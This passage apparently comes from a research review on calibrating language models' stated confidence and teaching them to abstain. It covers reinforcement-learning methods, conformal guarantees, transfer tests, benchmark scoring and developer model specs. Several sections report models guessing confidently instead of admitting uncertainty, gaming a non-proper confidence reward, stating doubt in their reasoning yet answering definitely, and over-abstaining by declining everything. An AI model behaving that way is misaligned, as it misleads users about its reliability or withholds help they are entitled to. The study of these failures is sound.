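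The experiments suggest that RLCR can lower accuracy in some set-ups but does not always do so. On the 2024 competition problems, Ma and colleagues report an accuracy of 32.8% with RLCR, compared with 40.0% after correctness-only training. That competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%, but on one set of programming problems it fell from 32.0% to 26.7%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports no loss after training the same base model on the same collection of maths problems. Accuracy on maths was 65.3% with RLCR and 64.2% with correctness-only training. Both papers describe GRPO with the division that RLCR's designers removed, so it is possible that neither reproduced the method exactly.

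Ma and colleagues' own method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the answer, and a separate reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Its accuracy on the maths benchmarks averaged 60.8%, and its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. The confidence reward compares the stated confidence with a blend of the response's own correctness and the success rate of its group. It uses the absolute difference between them instead of the squared difference, so it is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues note. If correctness and the group's success rate are weighted equally and the model is right 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right would then earn the most reward by always stating 80% confidence.

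### Confidences that start out bunched

Even a well-designed reward can only act on the confidences that a model states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per maths question from three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The stated confidences clustered at a few high values, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. Confidences for wrong answers showed the same pattern.

Reinforcement learning has difficulty changing this, because the push towards any number is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model says 95% in 99 responses out of 100 and 50% in the remaining one. Saying 50% has a lower expected Brier penalty than saying 95% (0.25 against 0.45), but the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the model used the two numbers equally often. The same factor made it hard for Che and colleagues' models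 to recover from total abstention. If the model never says 50%, it can't learn from the reward that 50% would have been better.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, calibration error fell, but the model still used only a few different confidence values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had reduced its average error by moving between these few values, without adjusting much to the difficulty of the task. RLCR still improved how well confidences ranked right answers above wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.72 before training to 0.82 in the paper's final results on maths.

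Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, the target is 0.7 for a right response and 0.2 for a wrong one, so the targets still average 0.4 across all the responses. The model solves many problems always or never, so most targets are exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the target confidences from all the selected responses but learns to imitate the reasoning from only the correct ones.

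When RLCR started from this model, its calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and its accuracy rose slightly. Four other methods improved too. On unfamiliar subjects, fine-tuning alone lowered confidence but also made it worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.61 compared with 0.66 for the untrained model.

### Questions with no outcome to score

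Training a model to state probabilities suits the question about the village. If the model answers correctly for 30% of equally obscure places, the reward trains it to say 30%. The method also suits a coin toss or a biological experiment, as long as each training question has an observed outcome. As with any calibrated probability, readers can't tell from the number which kind of uncertainty it represents.

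A model could respond to ambiguous wording by listing the possible answers with a probability for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers this way. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, its confidence that at least one of the three was right had a calibration error of only 0.02, but on questions with missing paragraphs the error was 0.44. The model tended to make its three probabilities add up to 1, although the correct answer was among them less than 30% of the time. Training did not correct this, just as it did not undo the bunching. A model whose probabilities always add up to 1 cannot indicate that all its answers are probably wrong, which would be the most useful response to many unsettled questions.

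A normative claim, such as one about the right to strike, has no outcome to compare a forecast with. Turtel and colleagues excluded every question they could not resolve unambiguously, and Tan and colleagues assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers. A model trained on such data will still state a confidence about a normative claim if asked. That number depends on how the model generalises from factual questions, and nobody can calculate its calibration error.

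A developer could supply artificial outcomes for ambiguous inputs. Survey responses would only teach the model to forecast public opinion, but using coin flips as labels should teach it to say 50%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards would be especially harmful with coin flips, because if 52% of them happened to come up "true", it would push the model towards 99%.

Counting every definite answer to a normative claim as wrong would be more informative. RLCR's reward would then be −q², so the model should learn to give zero confidence to both "yes" and "no". For the village, by contrast, its confidences in the different districts should add up to about 1. Training would not stall when every response in a group was wrong, as it can with the threshold reward, because responses with lower confidence would still earn more. But on normative claims, the model would have to unlearn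 its tendency to make the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1.

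## Transfer tests: does learned abstention carry over to new kinds of question?

To train a model to abstain, developers need questions for which somebody knows the right answer or knows that there isn't one. Elicitation is for questions where nobody knows. Developers would therefore have to train on trivia or school maths and hope that the model also abstains when it should on questions such as what a set of safety experiments implies.

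This is easy-to-hard generalization, but abstaining correctly requires the model's confidence to generalize along with its answers. A model could keep choosing the best answers on harder questions and still misjudge how likely they are to be right.

### From trivia to search queries

Terven and colleagues tested this directly in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-14B to abstain on questions from TriviaQA, then tested it on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine. They scored it with the threshold rule at 0.65 and 0.85, which were also new to the model because reinforcement learning had used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90.

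They tried four variants of reinforcement learning, which differed in how many responses the training compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three, and whether the penalty for errors followed the stated threshold or stayed fixed.

The alternative was a selector, a copy of the model trained separately on 8,000 of the original model's answers to estimate whether a proposed answer is right. The researchers used another 500 TriviaQA questions to turn its scores into probabilities. The system shows an answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeds the threshold. A simpler filter does the same with the original model's own judgement of whether the answer is true. The table averages results over both thresholds and gives scores in points per 100 questions.

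| System | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Trained in groups of four, one threshold per question | −0.9 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.8 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| Trained in groups of eight, one threshold per question | −0.1 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.6 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
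| Trained in groups of eight, all thresholds | +0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| The same, with a fixed penalty | −2.7 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.7 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Filter using the model's own judgement | +2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | +4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors on them. Nearly all the extra coverage came at the threshold of 0.85, where the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions and the selector answered 20.9%. At 0.65, both answered about 40% of the questions, but selective risk was 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the filter. Rescaling the model's own judgement with the same 8,000 labels brought no improvement, so the selector had learned something that this judgement did not capture.

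The reinforcement-learning results are less clear. Larger groups, varied thresholds and a matching penalty each helped on average, but the direction of the effect changed between training runs, and all three margins of error included zero. One possible reason is that the threshold has no effect on the training signal when every response in a group is an answer rather than an abstention.

On NQ-Open, every system did worse than one that always abstained. The selector abstained more often, answering 9.5% of the questions instead of 30.9%, but 43% of those answers were wrong.

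### Good ranking and bad decisions

The selector ranked answers on NQ-Open much better than the original model did, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the decision to answer depends on their level. The selector gave 4.3% of the answers a probability above 0.85, and only 66% of those were right, so at a threshold of 0.85 the system lost points by showing them.

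Recalibrating on NQ-Open questions would lower these probabilities, but it requires labels for those questions and might not have been enough. On a panel of 200 NQ-Open questions, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 cut coverage from 17.0% to 2.2%, while selective risk stayed between 35% and 41%. The selector seems to have ranked many wrong answers low without finding a top group that was reliably right. The evidence for this is thin, because the 0.90 threshold left only about 13 answers across the three training runs.

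Some of the errors were grading mistakes, because the automatic grader marked an answer wrong if it didn't match one of the accepted wordings. Terven and colleagues had one person review 150 responses with suggestions from ChatGPT. The reviewer judged that 40 responses the grader had marked wrong were right, and found none marked right that were wrong. With these corrections, the selector's NQ-Open score rose from −1.2 to −0.4, with an error range of −1.5 to +0.6, so it may have done about as well as always abstaining. Its lead over the filter on TriviaQA hardly changed. The selector had also learned from the automatic labels, which may have trained it to reject correct answers with unusual wording.

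Kamath, Jia and Liang studied this problem in 2020 in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. According to Terven and colleagues' summary, a model's raw confidence was unreliable on questions from a new domain, so Kamath and colleagues trained a separate calibrator to predict errors. The calibrator benefited from training on examples from a different outside domain. Terven and colleagues trained their own selector only on TriviaQA, so more varied training questions might have helped it.

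Other recent tests also find that ranking transfers better than decisions about when to abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in a correct answer. When both withheld the same share of answers, a probe trained on GSM8K's school problems worked almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. Transfer in the other direction was slightly weaker. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), a probe trained to abstain on one reasoning test still detected insufficient information on another with an AUROC of 0.93. The losses came from its answers and from a decision rule fixed during training. A version trained on different questions scored 68.2% on the new test, below the untrained model's 70.2% with a prompt that offered "cannot answer" as an option.

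### Guarantees that depend on familiar questions

Conformal abstention chooses the threshold so that errors stay below a set limit. It applies the idea behind the conformal label sets used with probes to the decision to answer. In the version that Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, a model produces several answers to each question, and its confidence is the number that agree. The researchers take n calibration questions with known answers and choose the lowest threshold for which

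(number of wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. With 200 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the system may show at most 19 wrong answers. On a new question, the probability that it shows a wrong answer is then at most 10%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

The limit applies to the share of all questions answered wrongly, including questions the system declines in the total. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong meets a limit of 10%, although its selective risk is 50%. The guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, but a poor score lowers coverage. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, agreement among its answers can't distinguish the error from knowledge, and the system may have to decline every question to meet a strict limit.

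The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same source ensures this. The condition fails if the method is calibrated on questions that people can check and then used on questions they can't.

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia et al., 2026) tested the effect of harder questions. Its system samples several chains of reasoning and abstains unless the leading answer gets a large enough share of a weighted vote. The researchers set the threshold on 200 GSM8K problems with an error limit of 5%, then tested it on MATH, a harder collection. Gemma 4 E4B, whose accuracy fell from 91% to 59%, gave wrong answers to 34.1% of the problems, almost seven times the limit, because it got more problems wrong and its wrong answers passed the threshold more often. A 1.5-billion-parameter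 reasoning model gave wrong answers to 15.0%. Qwen3 1.7B stayed within the limit at 4.3%, but the two collections were about equally hard for it.

Calibrating on MATH and testing on GSM8K produced the opposite problem, with Gemma declining every question, including the 91% it would have answered correctly. In a test with a 10% error limit, 25 labelled MATH problems were enough to reduce its errors on MATH from 40.9% to 6.1%, though it then answered only 19% of the MATH questions. A few labels on the new questions can therefore bring errors back under the limit, but elicitation has to work without such labels.

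*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a system calibrated on easy questions answered none of the hard ones, a safer but equally useless outcome. The test design partly caused this result, because it defined difficulty by the same score the system used to decide when to abstain.

Guaranteeing a minimum coverage as well as a maximum risk is harder still. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) assume that the mix of questions changes but the chance of error on any given question stays the same. They prove that even then, no procedure can reliably certify both guarantees in general, however much data it has, if all it knows about the change is a bound on how much more common any question can become. When they moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, their method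 refused to issue a certificate. Refusing is sensible for an elicitation method too, provided that its users are willing to do without the answers.

Feedback can replace the exchangeability condition. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) adjusts the threshold after every question and controls selective risk over time, even if an adversary chooses the questions. But users have to tell the system whether each answer was right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) avoids labels by using agreement between a model's answers. When the language of the questions changed, its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. This is encouraging for questions without labels, although agreement can't expose a mistake that the model makes consistently.

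### From one kind of unsettled question to another

A harder test changes the reason for abstaining. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on questions involving dates. Some had no answer, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, after her divorce in 1965. They then tested the models on three sets of questions that didn't involve time.

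Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention on the reading questions. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, but also 1,047 answerable ones. After training on the easier date questions, it declined only 11 unanswerable and 4 answerable ones. The training favored answering, since only 12.4% of the date questions were unanswerable and a right answer earned up to 2 points, while a correct abstention earned only 1. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on example answers had the opposite effect, raising correct abstentions on the reading questions from 193 to 1,062 and mistaken ones from 19 to 330. Both models changed how often they abstained, but neither result shows a clear gain in telling answerable from unanswerable questions.

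Training on more unanswerable questions can make a model decline everything, as happened when Zhou and colleagues raised their share to 50%. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same problem in a maze where an agent could head for a goal or take an easy safe exit. With one standard algorithm, the agent always took the exit once its reward was at least 0.3 times that of the goal. They replaced the average reward with a weighted sum of the logarithms of the probability of success and the probability of avoiding an error, which keeps pushing the model away from either extreme. On competition maths, this cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

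Over-abstention is easy to miss if a test contains only unanswerable questions. The history, maths and graduate-level science tests in *AbstentionOPSD* contain equal numbers of solvable and unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would be right only half the time.

Some evidence suggests that abstention on different kinds of question has a common mechanism. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, compared activations on answerable and unanswerable questions of three kinds: missing evidence, unsolvable maths and false premises. They extracted the direction that the three differences had most in common. Adding it to the activations made three models abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions that they had previously answered, and subtracting it suppressed abstention. For example, Llama 3.1 with the direction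 added denied that anyone had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, though Cleopatra did. The direction can therefore produce abstention across subjects, but these trivia questions were answerable, so the experiment doesn't show that models activate the direction when they should abstain.

Liang and colleagues report broader success with Abstain-R1, which declined unanswerable questions more often than its starting model in most of eight subjects. Its fine-tuning data covered more than the maths used in reinforcement learning, which weakens the evidence of transfer. Models that abstain better on one kind of question may even abstain worse on another. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on many kinds of unanswerable question, models that answered more accurately abstained better on maths problems with missing details but worse on questions about events after their training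 data ended.

### Where labels for "unsettled" could come from

If abstention depends on the kind of question used in training, the choice of labels matters, because a model learns a somewhat different skill from each source of labels. It may also find a way to predict the labels that is easier than learning the skill.

| Source of the label | What it can teach | Shortcut it invites |
|---|---|---|
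| Invented people, places or words | Notice when no facts about a name are available | Decline strange spellings |
| Facts from after the training cutoff | Notice when an event is too recent | Decline recent dates and words such as "latest" |
| The model's own errors | Predict when an answer will be wrong | Decline whole topics, or questions that look hard |
| Disagreement among samples or probes | Notice when the model has no stable answer | Decline questions with several right answers |
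| Human judgement that a claim is normative | Separate what is from what ought to be | Decline anything political |

Unlike questions with invented names, questions about facts from after the training cutoff can involve real, familiar people and places. A question about who won a well-known prize the year after the cutoff looks just like one about an earlier winner. But the "unknown" label stops being correct when developers train the model on newer text, and some later facts are predictable. For example, a model trained before an election may still answer correctly that one was held, because the law required one that year.

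Labels based on a model's errors fit that model most closely, but they become outdated as the model changes, as Zhang and colleagues note. Mistakes in grading, such as those in Terven and colleagues' study, produce wrong labels. The labels also require an answer key, so they can't cover a claim about the right to strike, which has none.

Disagreement is the only source in the table that a developer can collect on the target questions without human labels. It would detect a model that names three different districts for the village, but not the bootstrapped prompts that labelled every liberal answer as correct, because those labels were consistent.

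Only human judgement directly identifies normative claims. People would have to agree on mixed cases, such as the claim about the minimum wage. They would also have to supply factual political claims as counterexamples, so that the model couldn't succeed just by recognising political text.

Combining sources should make each shortcut less useful, since strange spellings don't predict which familiar questions a model will get wrong. But the model might not find what the sources have in common, and could instead learn four separate shortcuts and fail on a fifth kind of question.

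### A proposed experiment

The following proposed experiment would test whether a model that learned abstention from the first four sources also abstains on normative claims when the method has no labels for those claims.

Researchers would pair each kind of unsettled training question with settled questions that share its shortcut. For example, they would pair invented villages with real, oddly named ones that the model knows, and events after the cutoff with recent events from before it. They would train on three sources at a time and test on the fourth. These trial runs have labels, so the researchers could use them to choose the training method, the layer for any probe and the threshold. They would then train on all four sources and change nothing afterwards.

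The target questions would be matched pairs, such as "The law ought to protect the right to strike" and "The law of this country protects the right to strike", with "this country" replaced by the name of a country whose law the model reliably knows. The model should decline the first and answer the second. The researchers would use human labels for the pairs only once, to compute the final score, because a real user wouldn't have them.

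A second target set would contain questions about real, obscure villages with ordinary names. A model that declined to answer these but gave verdicts on the right to strike would have learned only to recognise missing knowledge. If it declined both halves of the political pairs, it would probably have learned to avoid politics.

The researchers would report AUROC and the threshold score separately, since the first can be high when the second is poor. For example, with 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.85, each correct answer would earn 0.15 points and each error would lose 0.85, with any verdict on a normative claim counted as an error. A model that correctly answers 90 of the factual claims and gives verdicts on 10 of the normative ones would earn 13.5 points and lose 8.5. If it gave verdicts on 20 normative claims, it would lose 17 points and score worse than a model that always abstains.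 The researchers would also compare the model with a simple filter that declines every sentence containing "ought" or "should", and some pairs would need to express the normative claim without those words.

The last step would apply the fixed abstention score to Canavan and colleagues' mixture of maths and politics. Bootstrapped prompting would run twice, once as before and once without the items that the score marks as unsettled. If the second run still used liberal claims as examples of "true", the score would have failed to remove the unsettled claims that can mislead elicitation.

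## Observation: how released models handle questions they cannot settle

Most of the training experiments used small models and questions with an answer key. Released models are much larger, and people ask them about obscure villages, vague sentences and the right to strike, without saying which kind of question they are asking. Developers publish descriptions of how these models should respond, so outsiders can check the models' answers against them.

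### What developers ask for

OpenAI revised its description, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is honesty, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. The Taiwanese report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) says the model should also be objective by default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that they would like it. For example, it shouldn't tailor its verdict on the right to strike to suit a user who seems to be a trade unionist.

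Earlier versions gave these rules different strengths. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists objectivity as a "user-level" rule in the February 2025 version, but expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions as only guidelines. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that a user has to override a user-level rule explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline. A request for a one-word answer might therefore have been enough to stop a model from expressing doubt.

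Mowshowitz reports that the new version tells the model to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and to ask for clarification when needed. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Unsettled questions are often among those difficult cases.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "calibrated" among the constitution's components of honesty. Under the constitution, Claude should acknowledge when it doesn't know something and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, Claude should by default offer balanced information, and it may decline to share its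 own view while acknowledging that it has one. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly.

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions but to remain factually accurate on every topic. A model that followed this guidance would decline to say whether the law should protect strikes, but would still say whether a particular country's law does.

Models' behaviour often differs from these aims. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models did not yet fully follow the new version, and *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do.

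### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation for one of these gaps. The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Birthdays are the paper's main example, and the district of a small village is similar. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

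Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the second part of the argument is that most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing is therefore at least as good as abstaining, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

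They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. This is the same threshold rule as before, with every reward divided by 1 − t. They want the main benchmarks to adopt such scoring, because a separate test for false answers would have little influence while the popular leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

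OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard. The last three rows of the table show scores in points per 100 questions, calculated from the published percentages under different scoring rules.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Withheld | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 24 | 22 |
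| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model scores higher when errors carry no penalty, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty, the newer model scores much higher than the older one, but a system that declined every question would outscore both. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told the models about these penalties.

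### Objections to stated thresholds

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, objected on commercial grounds in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025) that people used to confident answers might abandon a chatbot that often says it doesn't know. Estimating confidence well also takes more computation, which is easier to justify for a medical decision than for a casual question. This suggests that developers may have reasons to favour guessing even under a new scoring rule, though it doesn't refute the analysis of test scores.

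It is also unclear whether models can follow a stated threshold. When Terven and colleagues trained a model with this kind of instruction, changing the threshold hardly affected how often it answered, and better scoring would reveal the problem but not solve it.

The remedy also requires an answer key. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguity that depends on what the user had in mind. In their example, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Their scoring is even less useful for questions about the right to strike, unless someone labels every verdict an error.

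### Scores that count withheld answers

Some benchmarks now penalize wrong answers. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.5. On the index's scale of −100 to 100, only three of the models in the first round scored above zero, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8.

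Gemini 3 Pro, released that same month, scored 13. It answered about 54% of the questions correctly, more than any earlier model. But when it didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of abstaining. Out of 100 questions, it got about 54 right and 40 wrong and declined about 6. A model that answered 13 questions, all correctly, and declined the other 87 would have the same index, so the index alone doesn't show whether a model answers many questions correctly or avoids wrong answers by declining.

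Artificial Analysis calls the 88% figure a hallucination rate. This rate excludes right answers, so it measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. It differs from selective risk, which was about 43% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that declined every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of zero, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy.

In January 2026 Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its overall index of model intelligence. Developers advertise their positions on that index, so this is closer to what Kalai and colleagues wanted than another separate test would be. However, every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so the test can measure whether a model would guess the village's district but not whether it would treat the right to strike as settled.

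### Questions that nobody can answer

*AbstentionBench* covers more kinds of question, combining 20 data sets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions in six categories: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the information is out of date, the question is subjective, the context is incomplete, or the user's intention is unclear. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Another language model judges the replies, and pointing out what is wrong with the question counts as abstaining.

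None of the 20 models tested handled all six categories well, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning made performance worse, with reasoning models abstaining 24% less often on average than similar models without it. The drop also occurred on maths and science questions, the focus of such training. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer, as Qwen3-4B did in *AbstentionOPSD*.

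As with Qwen3-4B, the likely reason is that training mostly rewards giving a final answer. A carefully written instruction to abstain when appropriate raised the abstention rates, so the models could recognise at least some of the flaws without further training, and the low rates partly reflect their default behaviour.

These results are from mid-2025, and later models may have improved. In *Why Don't You Know?*, for instance, GPT-5.4's stated confidence remained much more reliable on ambiguous questions than GPT-4.1's. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also describe an August 2026 update to its instructions that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

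### Taking sides on contested questions

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, measured which side models take on moral questions and how firmly they take it. Their survey, MoralChoice, contains 687 scenarios with a clear answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to tell a white lie. They gave 28 models two possible actions for each scenario, varied the wording and the order of the options, and measured how consistently each model chose the same action.

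Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Canavan and colleagues wanted this pattern from elicitation methods but did not get it. Some models, however, were uncertain even in clear scenarios because their choices changed with the wording. Several commercial models also agreed with one another on ambiguous scenarios, which may only mean that their developers trained them in similar ways.

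The format of a question can strongly affect a model's answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular questionnaire that asks people to agree or disagree with political statements. Researchers who give it to models often add an instruction that forces a choice. Without that instruction, the models gave substantially different answers, and their answers changed again when they could reply in their own words. A truth score also forces a choice, so a released model could give a user a balanced account of strikes and still produce a lopsided truth score on the same claim.

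Developers now run their own tests. In October 2025 OpenAI published one with about 500 questions on 100 political topics. The test counts a response as biased if the model presents a political opinion as its own or refuses to engage without good reason, so the best response is usually an account of the main positions. The following month Anthropic published a test that pairs requests from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the two replies. Claude Opus 4.1 treated the two sides evenly in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the requests and Llama 4 refused 9%. A Claude model graded the replies, but Anthropic reported similar results with other graders.

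A model can treat both sides of a question evenly without being uncertain about it. It could write equally good essays for and against a right to strike while its activations, or its answer to a forced question, strongly favoured one side. *IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2025), which uses realistic writing requests about 212 political issues, found signs of such a preference. The models tested leaned in similar directions on many of the issues, and on a subset of US issues their answers were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

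### Confidence in their own answers

Users can also ask a model how sure it is of an answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the model's reply depends on who seems to have given that answer. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. For each model, they used a pretrained version and a version trained to follow instructions.

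On average, instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but increased calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format, which marks each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's, increased the error further, to 0.22. Most of the increase therefore came from the training, though people normally use these models in the chat format.

In the main experiment, the researchers showed a model a question with one of the four options as the answer. They placed this answer either in the assistant's message or in the user's, then asked how likely it was to be correct. Everything else stayed the same. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's message: by 16 points when they measured the probability of "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high".

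The effect varied widely, from 35 points for Qwen3 30B to 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B when the models stated percentages. A difference of 16 points can easily change a decision to abstain. For example, if a model gives an answer a probability of 0.90 when the answer is its own and 0.74 when it comes from a user, a threshold of 0.85 would allow the answer only when it is the model's own.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a simple fix: present the model's answer as the user's before asking about it. This improved calibration without retraining. But three of the four options are always wrong, so a calibrated model's confidence would average 25% across the four. Anything that makes an overconfident model more doubtful, including a general distrust of users, will lower the error on such a test. Based on a further analysis, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overconfidence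 in the model's own answers. The fix would need testing on sets where most proposed answers are right, since extra doubt could do harm there.

The results are also relevant to choosing a model for elicitation. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B had a calibration error of only 0.03 when asked whether an answer to an exam question was true. Canavan and colleagues used the same model, so its good calibration on exam questions evidently did not prevent their methods from being overconfident about political claims.

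### Why an answer was withheld

When a released model replies that it can't answer, it may lack the knowledge, as with the village, or be following a rule, and the reply alone doesn't show which. In one case in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a confidential instruction forbids the model to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions contain that word. The answer is in the model's instructions, but the approved reply is that it can't help. In another case, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and the model should reply that it can't give direct financial advice, whatever it could infer about the company.

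Caution may also be a matter of style that developers adjust between versions. OpenAI's notes for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A survey repeated after such an update could find fewer hedged answers even if the model's knowledge had not changed. Lim and colleagues produced the opposite effect directly by altering models' activations to make them abstain.

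A tester can sometimes narrow down the cause. If a model declines to name the village's district but names the correct one all ten times it is told to guess, it probably had the information. Scattered guesses mean it probably didn't. The test is much less useful for a question about the right to strike. Ten identical verdicts could come from a stable opinion, from training on one party's arguments or from the forced choice itself, and no answer key can separate these explanations. Researchers can look for further clues in the activations of open models, but outsiders can see only the replies of most leading commercial models.
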